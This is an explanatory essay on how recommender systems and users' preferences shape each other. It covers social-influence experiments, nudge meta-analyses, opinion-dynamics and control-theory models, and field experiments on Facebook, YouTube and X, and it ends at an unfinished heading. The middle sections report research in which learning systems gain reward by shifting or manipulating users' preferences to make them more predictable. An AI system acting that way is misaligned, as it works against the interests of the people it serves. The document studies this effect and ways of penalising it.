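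Popular songs became more popular in these worlds than in the group without counts, and unpopular songs did worse. Which songs became popular also varied from world to world. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of 48 in the group without counts, but it finished first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so appeal had some influence.

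One version of the experiment showed the songs in a grid, and the other showed them in a single column sorted by downloads. Sorting made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. The sorted column is closer to how a feed works, since it shows download counts and also gives the most downloaded songs the advantage of being at the top.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity ranking, so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most popular. The actual popularity of most songs moved towards their false rank, but the very best songs recovered over time, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. Listeners' own taste acted as negative feedback, though slowly and only for some songs.

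Music Lab's songs were free and unfamiliar, so visitors had little besides other people's choices to guide them and risked nothing by following those choices. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found a similar effect on a working social news site. They gave randomly chosen comments a single upvote or downvote as soon as the comments were posted. The extra upvote raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average, while other users corrected the extra downvotes. If a similar pattern holds on other sites, the likes that a recommender learns from will reflect more undeserved success than undeserved failure.

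### How large are the effects of nudges?

These experiments were mostly designed to find an effect, and journals prefer to publish studies that find one. This publication bias has caused a long argument about nudges. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would make nudges fairly powerful. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed the same data with a method that estimates how many weak or null results are missing, and the average fell to 0.04.

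| Type of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |

Autoplay and ranking belong in the last row, structure. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for information and assistance, but the evidence for structure was undecided. When they used only the most precise result from each study, it leaned towards an effect of about 0.23. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also found averages near zero using three other corrections, but it named defaults as an exception to its title. That the overall average falls to near zero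 after correction is therefore a weaker objection to claims about autoplay than it first appears, though it is a good reason to distrust any single impressive study.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided the problem of missing results by getting the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Most of these results were unpublished. In 26 published academic papers, nudges increased the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, from an average of 26.0%. In 126 trials by the nudge units, covering more than 23 million people, nudges increased it by 1.4 points, from 17.2%.

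The academic studies were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge compared with about 10,000 in the government trials, so more of their large effects could have been luck. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. In their 2020 draft, they wrote that this selection could explain the whole gap. In the version published in 2022, they estimated that it explained about 70% and attributed most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The government teams relied heavily on letters and emails, and the comparison left out changes to defaults, so it also provides little evidence about autoplay.

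Newer and larger reviews have reached similar results. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063. After the same kind of correction, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that behavioural interventions without payments help to mitigate climate change. A small effect can still matter on a large platform, since 1.4 percentage points of an app's billion users is 14 million people.

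An average effect also doesn't show how much nudges differ. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), an article on the blog Replication Index, points out that the corrected models imply a wide spread of true effects around an average near zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the model that Maier and colleagues used. The article also objects that these models assume a symmetrical bell curve, and so imply many harmful or backfiring nudges that nobody has observed. It could instead be that most nudges do almost nothing and a few work well.

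This spread matters for recommenders because a platform can test many nudges and keep whichever works best. If effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of ten designs chosen at random would have an expected effect of about 0.5. That estimate is generous because it assumes that the platform can tell which design is best and that the spread comes from the designs themselves. Szaszi and colleagues suspect that much of the spread could come from publication bias, which may be worse in some parts of the literature than in others.

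### Personalised and repeated nudges

Defenders of the argument about recommenders can reply that results from one-off nudges, such as a letter about a pension, might greatly underestimate the effect of a feed. A feed can act as what Yeung calls a hypernudge, which adapts to each person and can nudge them again moments later. This reply is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Repetition seems to help. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*, Milkman and colleagues sent Walmart pharmacy patients one of 22 text reminders about flu vaccination. The reminders increased vaccination by 2.0 percentage points on average, and the most effective ones were repeated on several days and told patients that a shot was waiting for them. Some effects also last after the nudges stop. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) note in *Emotion Beyond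 Bias* that the effect of home energy reports, which households receive repeatedly, fades by only 10 to 20% a year after the reports end. Allcott and colleagues saw a similar pattern when their payments ended.

But a text message sent on several days doesn't adapt to the patient. To test the reply properly, researchers would have to assign some people to a nudge that keeps adapting to them and others to a fixed version of it, which none of these studies did. People may also learn to ignore a nudge they see a hundred times a day, in which case repetition would weaken its effect.

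### Staying because others stay

People can use an app reluctantly for reasons other than bias. The woman with the recipe might watch videos of arguments in car parks because her friends will be talking about them the next day. If so, she could be acting rationally, not out of habit, and still wish the app did not exist.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Economists usually measure what an app is worth to people by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students how they would value giving it up together with the other students, and attached real money to the answers.

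In the 2023 draft of the study, students would have had to be paid an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram if others stayed. But they would have paid $28 and $10 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. The published version also found both apps beneficial by the usual measure and harmful once the disadvantage of being left out is counted. The researchers call this a product market trap. The trap may be less severe for adults, whose social lives depend less on a single campus.

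A trap cannot explain why participants in *Digital Addiction* chose to limit their own use, because they did so while their friends carried on, which a person caught in a trap would avoid. It could explain part of the use that remained, and traps and self-control problems can also add to each other. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's use increases other people's, self-control problems will affect a whole population more than their estimate suggests.

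The platform's logs would look much the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A less tempting feed could help someone who has trouble stopping, but it wouldn't help a student who stays because her friends are there.

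## What happens when recommendations and preferences shape each other

Few studies of real platforms follow the whole feedback loop, so researchers mostly use mathematical models to study its long-term effects. They can run a model for thousands of rounds and directly inspect the simulated user's opinions, which no platform can do with a real user.

### One reader and one news site

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, describe a reader who gets news about a single issue from a site that recommends one article at a time. Her opinion is a number between −1 (firmly against) and +1 (firmly in favour), and each article has a stance of either −1 or +1. After every article, her opinion changes according to this rule:

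*o*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *o*(0) + *b* · *o*(*t*) + *c* · *p*(*t*)

Here *o*(0) is the opinion she started with, *o*(*t*) is her current opinion and *p*(*t*) is the article's stance. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. A large *a* means she keeps returning to her original view, and a large *c* means each article moves her a lot.

The reader also has a confirmation bias, meaning she prefers material that supports what she already believes. She clicks on an article with probability ½ + ½ · *o* · *p*, so at an opinion of 0.30 she clicks on 65% of the positive articles she sees and 35% of the negative ones. The site has no access to her opinion. It first shows her one article of each kind, in random order, and compares the share of clicks each side has received. It then recommends the side with the larger share 95% of the time and the other side 5%, and updates the comparison after every article.

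Suppose that *a* is 0.15, *b* is 0.70, *c* is 0.15 and the reader starts at 0.30. Her average opinion settles at the point where the rule leaves it unchanged:

*o* = (*a* · *o*(0) + *c* · *m*) / (*a* + *c*)

The new symbol, *m*, is the average stance of the articles she sees. If the positive side stays ahead, *m* is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and her opinion settles at (0.045 + 0.135)/0.30 = 0.60. If the negative side stays ahead, *m* is −0.90 and her opinion settles at −0.30. If the site picked articles at random, *m* would be zero and her opinion would settle at 0.15.

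The same person can therefore end up clearly in favour or moderately against, depending on which side gets more of the early clicks. Her positive leaning gives the positive side an advantage, but luck also matters. After the first two articles, there is about a 41% chance that the positive side is ahead and about a 13% chance that the negative side is. Otherwise they are level, and the site picks at random. Two negative articles in a row move an opinion of 0.30 to just below zero. She then prefers negative articles, and her clicks tend to keep the negative side ahead. But an early lead doesn't always last. In one simulation by Rossi and colleagues, the positive side took over after a mostly negative start.

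With these weights, a reader who starts anywhere between −0.90 and 0.90 can reach either ending. A more extreme reader's original view pulls her back too strongly for the opposite side to keep its lead.

Once the reader has settled at −0.30, she clicks on 65% of negative articles and 35% of positive ones, the reverse of what she would have done at the start. The site's predictions now match her clicks, so an engineer who compared the two would find nothing wrong.

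Showing her more articles from the less-clicked side brings the two possible endings closer together, but the site loses clicks:

| Share of articles from the less-clicked side | If the positive side leads: opinion | Click rate | If the negative side leads: opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 25% | 0.40 | 60% | −0.10 | 52.5% |
| 50% (random) | 0.15 | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |

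The first click rate combines the reader's clicks on positive and negative articles. At an opinion of 0.60, she clicks on 80% of positive articles, which are 95% of what she sees, and 20% of negative ones. Extra randomness reduces clicks because she sees more articles she disagrees with and because her milder opinion makes her less likely to click on the rest. Averaged over both endings, halving the distance between them loses the site about three-quarters of the extra clicks it gained over random articles. Once the less-clicked side's share passes 35%, the negative side can no longer keep its lead with this reader.

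### Which assumptions do the work

The weights in this example are illustrative and do not come from measurements of real readers. The results depend heavily on these weights and on a few simplifications.

Rossi and colleagues deliberately assume that headlines sway the reader whether or not she clicks. A random mix of headlines pushes her equally in both directions, so any lasting bias must come from the recommendations. The researchers call the assumption conservative, because a reader influenced only by the articles she opened would add her own bias to the site's. This is a fair point about the direction of the effect, but how large it is depends on how persuasive the headlines are. If *c* is only 0.05 and *a* is 0.25, the same reader can only settle on the positive side, at 0.40, compared with 0.25 if the articles are random.

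The site is her only source of news. If half of her articles came from a balanced mix elsewhere, the endings would be about 0.38 and −0.08. She also has no friends to talk to. Rossi and colleagues mention research on Facebook that found people's social connections filtered political content more than the ranking algorithm did.

Her tendency to return to her original opinion has the opposite effect, keeping her away from the extremes. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a simpler loop without this tendency. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and the recommender shows content with a stance of 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content with a stance of 0 to everyone else. Each recommendation moves the user's opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards the content's stance. If that fraction is a tenth, two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 will be at about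 0.06 and 0.94 after twenty recommendations. Whether a model predicts mild or extreme opinions can therefore depend on whether it assumes that people tend to return to their original opinions.

In both models, people click on content only because they agree with it. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with content they find offensive or enraging, which fits the finding that replies on X match people's values poorly. A feed that learned from angry replies might show a reader more of what she opposes, and neither model covers how she would respond.

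Users in these models are also passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their preferences. Under some conditions, the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting their opinions. The woman with the recipe could do something similar by scrolling past the next argument, if she noticed what was happening.

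The reader's story shows that ordinary confirmation bias and a simple click counter are enough to shift someone's views, even if nobody intends to persuade her. It doesn't show how often this happens, so researchers have had to test for polarisation on real feeds.

### Measurement and manipulation

A reader who has drifted to −0.30 clicks on much the same things as one who always held that view. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, saw this as a general problem with recommenders. He argued that if most of the people a recommender learns from grew up with it and chose from whatever it offered them, their choices contain too little new information. A legitimate recommender, in his view, would need an "observatory" for studying people its own recommendations had not influenced, and without one it becomes "a system that measures which manipulations work".

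Lanier applied this to Amazon, Facebook and dating apps. He said no one could know whether Amazon's recommendations were more measurement or manipulation, because there was no baseline to compare them with. He described the result as "not so much a rise of evil as a rise of nonsense", and did not accuse the companies of plotting anything. He thought Netflix's recommendations distracted viewers from how few films it had available to stream, but he excused even this, arguing that a theatre is entitled to some showmanship.

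He was right about ordinary logs, but "no way to know" is too strong. A company can build an approximate baseline by withholding personalised recommendations from a randomly chosen holdout group. Because the selection is random, the company can attribute a large enough difference between this group and other users to the recommendations. In the news model, holdout readers who started at 0.30 and received random articles would average 0.15, and the site could compare everyone else with them.

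Even then, the company could miss a large effect unless it compared the spread of opinions as well as the averages. Suppose every reader starts at zero. Recommendations with the original weights would move about half of them to 0.45 and half to −0.45, while the holdout group would stay around zero. The average opinion would be about zero in both groups, even though almost everyone who received recommendations had moved.

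Other problems are harder to fix. Members of a new holdout group have usually used the platform for years, so its recommendations may already have shaped their tastes. Comparing them with other users measures only what recommendations add after the holdout begins, which is less than Lanier was asking for. Holdout members also talk to friends who still see the ordinary feed. And they choose from videos whose makers may have adapted to the ranking, since creators move towards formats that get high engagement, as De Pasquale and colleagues note.

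A temporary experiment can also change the recommender itself. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a feed briefly included more of one kind of content than usual. The recommender had rarely shown this content to some users, so it had little data on whether they liked it. Their responses provided that data, and the feed remained different after the intervention ended. A researcher who saw people watching more of this content a month later could easily conclude that their tastes had changed, when the recommender had only detected a taste they already had.

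Some platforms add a little randomness to their recommendations to learn more about their users. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube tested random exploration on 5% of its traffic and found that the extra information increased watch time by 0.07%. This isn't an observatory in Lanier's sense either, because a platform that occasionally shows a positive article to the reader at −0.30 can learn that she now dislikes such articles, but not that she used to prefer them.

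Comparison with a holdout group also measures only behaviour. It could show that recommendations had doubled the time the woman spends watching arguments, but not whether she had come to want to watch them.

### How a system can gain by changing its users

The news site in the model only compared two click rates, so it had no incentive to plan ahead. Other training methods can reward a system for the later effects of its recommendations, including effects on the people who receive them.

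Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. It has an incentive to change them whenever doing so would raise its score, but this incentive may stay hidden, meaning that the system does not learn to act on it. For example, if training rewards the system only for predicting the current click, it gets no reward for making the same person more predictable next month.

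To find out what could reveal such an incentive, the researchers used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Their system played against its own previous choice. Defecting always raised its score by half a point in the current round but lowered it by one point in the next. A system that always defected therefore scored −½ per round, while one that always cooperated scored zero. The researchers rewarded the system only for the current round, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it did.

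They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. The systems then often learned to cooperate, although the reward for each round had not changed. Copies that happened to give up half a point in one round tended to do better in later rounds, so they survived. The equivalent in a recommender would be showing something less popular today because it makes the user easier to predict tomorrow.

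Even without the competition between copies, a short-sighted reward did not always prevent this. Q-learning, a standard learning method, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, apparently because it did not separate the effects of its current choice from those of its previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Each recommendation increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive.

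Krueger and colleagues built the changes in interest into the simulation, so it shows that a training method can enlarge such changes, not that real feeds cause them. They tried to prevent this by moving each recommender between separate groups of users, so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation.

A platform's mix of users can also change without changing anyone's preferences. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. In each round, members of the smaller group have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, and members of the larger group have a 50% chance. Anyone who doesn't receive one leaves, and the newcomers resemble the people already there. The smaller group shrinks to a small fraction of the platform. From the logs alone, it might look as though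 the users' tastes had changed.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a feed for a few weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. If one version got more engagement partly because it had strengthened people's habits, the company would keep it without knowing why it did better. This is only an analogy, and we can't estimate the size of the effect from the toy recommender.

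### Planning for long-term engagement

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, can make the incentive explicit. The system can try to maximise engagement over a long series of recommendations instead of predicting the next click. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that suited what the feed offered. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so the system could get more engagement from them.

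| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty for preference shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The engagement column scores users' choices by the preferences they had at the time. The other two columns score the same choices by the preferences users began with and by those they would have developed with a random recommender. The long-horizon recommender increased engagement by about a third, but users gained nothing from their choices when scored by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' preferences, though less. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced somewhat less engagement but stayed much closer to what users had originally wanted.

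Both comparisons are debatable. If a system treats initial preferences as the standard, it will count every change as a loss, including an acquired taste for opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that nobody wants a recommender that keeps people's tastes fixed, and they added the random recommender as a rough stand-in for natural change. But random recommendations aren't neutral, because they mostly show people what is most common in the catalogue. Krueger and colleagues would rather remove a system's incentive to change people than reward it for keeping them the same, because good arguments also change people's minds.

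Carroll and colleagues hoped that companies could predict such shifts before releasing a recommender by training a model of users on past logs. In the simulation, this model ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it overestimated the combined score of the long-horizon system without a penalty, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. They designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of it happened in practice.

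More recent work has mostly refined the idea of a limit. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a total budget for how far a system may shift a person's preferences and a maximum shift for each step. Both are measured against a baseline policy, so a company using them would still have to find a baseline, which brings back Lanier's problem.

Current recommenders probably don't plan far enough ahead for this to matter much. The reinforcement-learning system that YouTube tested had a reward horizon of 4 to 10 hours, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, and the reported gains in watch time were below 1%. A horizon of a few hours can reward a system for keeping someone on the app this evening, but not directly for creating a taste that takes months to develop. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for recommendations as still largely experimental.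 Simulations give good reason to believe that the incentive exists, but there is little evidence that deployed systems act on it. However, a system can change preferences without planning ahead, as in the news model, where counting clicks was enough to change the reader's preferences.

### Recommenders as control systems

Control theory is the mathematics that engineers use to design thermostats, autopilots and other feedback systems. De Pasquale and colleagues apply it to recommenders by treating users, creators and the recommender as linked systems whose outputs affect one another. Companies don't usually design recommenders this way, and they can rank items by predicted engagement without working out the long-term effects of this feedback.

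In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) ask what would happen if a company wrote its aims into a single formula. The formula rewards engagement, which they represent as agreement between a recommendation and the user's opinion. It penalises extreme opinions, opinions that differ from what the user would think without the recommender, and very strong recommendations. The best policy is the one with the highest total score over an unlimited time. Mariano and Frasca ask when this policy is stable, meaning that opinions settle instead of growing more extreme without limit.

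For one user and one topic, the idea fits on a line. Let *x* be the distance of her opinion from a neutral baseline of zero, and *u* the strength and direction of the recommendation. The cost at each moment is:

*q* · *x*² + *r* · *u*² − *e* · *x* · *u*

The weight *q* combines the penalties for extreme and altered opinions, *r* is the penalty for strong recommendations and *e* is the reward for engagement. For any given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is *u* = *ex*/(2*r*). Putting this into the formula leaves a cost of:

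(*q* − *e*²/(4*r*)) · *x*²

If *q* is greater than *e*²/(4*r*), every departure from the baseline worsens the score, whatever the recommender shows. The optimal policy must then bring the opinion back to the baseline, so stability is guaranteed. If *e* is so large that *q* is less than *e*²/(4*r*), a strong opinion with a matching recommendation improves the score, and a stronger opinion improves it more. With *q* and *r* both equal to 1, the guarantee disappears once *e* reaches 2.

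But losing the guarantee doesn't by itself prove that the opinion will grow without limit. The formula may favour a strong opinion that the user won't keep, because she drifts back towards her own view. Suppose her opinion changes at a rate of −2*x* + *u*. To hold it at *x*, the recommender must keep showing her *u* = 2*x*, which incurs a penalty of (5 − 2*e*) · *x*² at each moment. The penalty stays positive until *e* reaches 2.5.

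| Engagement reward (*e*) | Guarantee | Under the lowest-cost policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds | Her opinion returns to the baseline |
| 2.2 | Lost | Her opinion still returns, but more slowly |
| 3 | Lost | No such policy exists: a more extreme opinion always improves the score |

A real opinion cannot grow for ever, so in practice the last case would mean pushing her as far as she would go.

A feed that only maximises engagement has no penalty for changing its users, so *q* is zero, and any reward for engagement removes the guarantee of stability. Whether such a feed is actually unstable depends on how firmly people hold their own views and how heavily strong recommendations are penalised. Stability is also a modest requirement, because a control engineer would call the reader in the news model stable if she settled at −0.30, even though she had changed sides.

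Mariano and Frasca give examples with two connected topics in which the outcome is worse. In one, the best policy exists but still lets an opinion grow without limit. In another, the formula puts no net penalty on a growing opinion, so the best policy does nothing to stop it. Their longer paper, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), describes five ways a design can fail outside the guaranteed range, and calls the conditions "design guardrails". In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), they construct policies that work inside that range. The best of these may require the opinions of everyone in the network before recommending anything to anyone, so they also design versions that use less information but perform somewhat worse.

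All of this assumes that the company can observe people's opinions, that it knows how people influence one another, that these influences stay the same, and that there is no limit to what the recommender can show. A company can easily check whether its chosen weights satisfy the condition. But to apply the resulting policy, it would have to work out people's opinions from their clicks, and an angry click can look the same as an approving one.

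## Field experiments on social media feeds

In the model of one reader and one news site, a more balanced mix of articles gave the reader milder opinions. Researchers have tried something similar on real people by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and then asking about their politics. Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. Participants typically rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Nearly all the experiments are about politics, so they are only indirect evidence about habits like watching arguments in car parks.

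### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran experiments on both platforms around the 2020 American presidential election and began publishing the results in 2023. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan, and Meta could not block publication.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The algorithm had therefore been showing users less of some of the material that critics expected it to promote. The switch had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

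In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the concern that Facebook creates echo chambers. The median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources.

The experiment had 23,377 participants and lasted three months. Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a random part of the sample, which cut those posts to 36.2% of what these participants saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the replacement posts came from politically mixed sources, and posts from the other side increased only modestly. The researchers measured eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and detected no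 change in any of them. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

Participants who were shown fewer like-minded posts reacted to a higher proportion of the ones they saw, perhaps because only the most appealing ones stayed near the top of their feeds. Without the experiment's limit on these posts, a recommender trained on those reactions might have moved them back up.

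These results count against the idea that Facebook's ranking was quickly pushing ordinary users apart. But only 6.9% of what the median user saw in 2020 was about politics, so most of the posts that moved down the feed must have been about other things. Nyhan and colleagues included such posts on purpose, because they can also carry political cues. Still, the experiment differed from the model, in which the reader saw only political articles.

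### A copy of YouTube

For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues avoided showing people more like-minded content. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, but only for one short session. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments.

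In three of these experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose the next from four recommendations, up to four times. The balanced version offered two videos from each side. The slanted version offered three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other, so each choice affected the next set of options. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The slanted version made liberals' video choices 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' choices 12 points more conservative, but it had almost no effect on their views about the policy. Liu and colleagues measured those views on a scale from 0 to 1. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

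The slanted version was weaker than "three to one" suggests. Someone choosing at random would have a 75% chance of staying on the opening video's side at the first choice. But each new set of options favors the side of the video just chosen, so the chance falls to 62.5% at the second choice, about 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. The average across the four choices is 12 percentage points higher than in the balanced version, which adds about half a video from the opening video's side per session. It would be surprising if such a small difference changed many people's views on gun control.

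The opening video was a stronger treatment and did have an effect. Among moderates who received slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, so the method could detect persuasion when it happened.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a recommender leads people to more and more extreme material. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Watching increasingly extreme videos made no detectable difference. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's recommendations after an extreme video were, if anything, slightly more moderate. But they collected these recommendations without using anyone's viewing history, so they could not observe how YouTube adapts to a particular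 person.

### Reranking hostile posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed how much of the content was hostile, whereas the previous two studies changed which side it came from. The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted the feed on X and had a language model check each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

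The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension changed the feed on the last seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts so far down the feed that the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. At the end, the treated group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics. Exposure rose by 23%, and feelings towards the other party cooled by 2.5 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the two results support each other because the effects went in opposite directions, as predicted. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

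In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts. These differences in emotion had disappeared by the final survey. That survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the extra warmth lasted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the American parties. This doesn't mean that reranking everyone's feed for a week would undo three years of that rise nationwide.

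The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. The revised version is called *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, and ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent less time on X. In the 2024 analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder ones. If that pattern holds, a recommender that learns from engagement would put more politics in a feed without favouring hostile political posts over milder ones. This seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranking selected angrier political tweets, although the two studies used different measures and took place more than a year apart.

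### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used this option, run without the company's help. The researchers paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

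The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets. None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
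| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People who switched the algorithm on moved to the right on current issues. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points (1.8 to 13.0) less likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. People who switched the algorithm off did not move back to the left. This asymmetry is probably not due to chance, because the second comparison included three times as many people and was precise enough to rule out a reversal of the same size.

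Gauthier and colleagues attribute this result to changes in whom people followed. About half of the participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off made no difference to whom people followed. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so an account that someone finds through the algorithm and follows keeps appearing after they switch the algorithm off. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

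This explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested only part of it. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again during the study, so the claim that its effects persist relies on combining results from two different groups of people. The researchers also didn't control whom people followed, so we can't tell how much of the change in opinion came from the new accounts and how much from seven weeks of different posts. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might still explain some of it.

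X's algorithm showed a higher share of conservative posts to Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, and mainly Republicans and independents changed their views. This differs from the news model's prediction that each reader drifts towards the side that got the early clicks. Following a recommended account can complete a feedback loop, but a ranking that simply favoured one side could produce the same result without learning from the people it influenced.

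The experiment can't show whether anyone intended that tilt. Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year earlier, but Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners.

### Six months on three platforms

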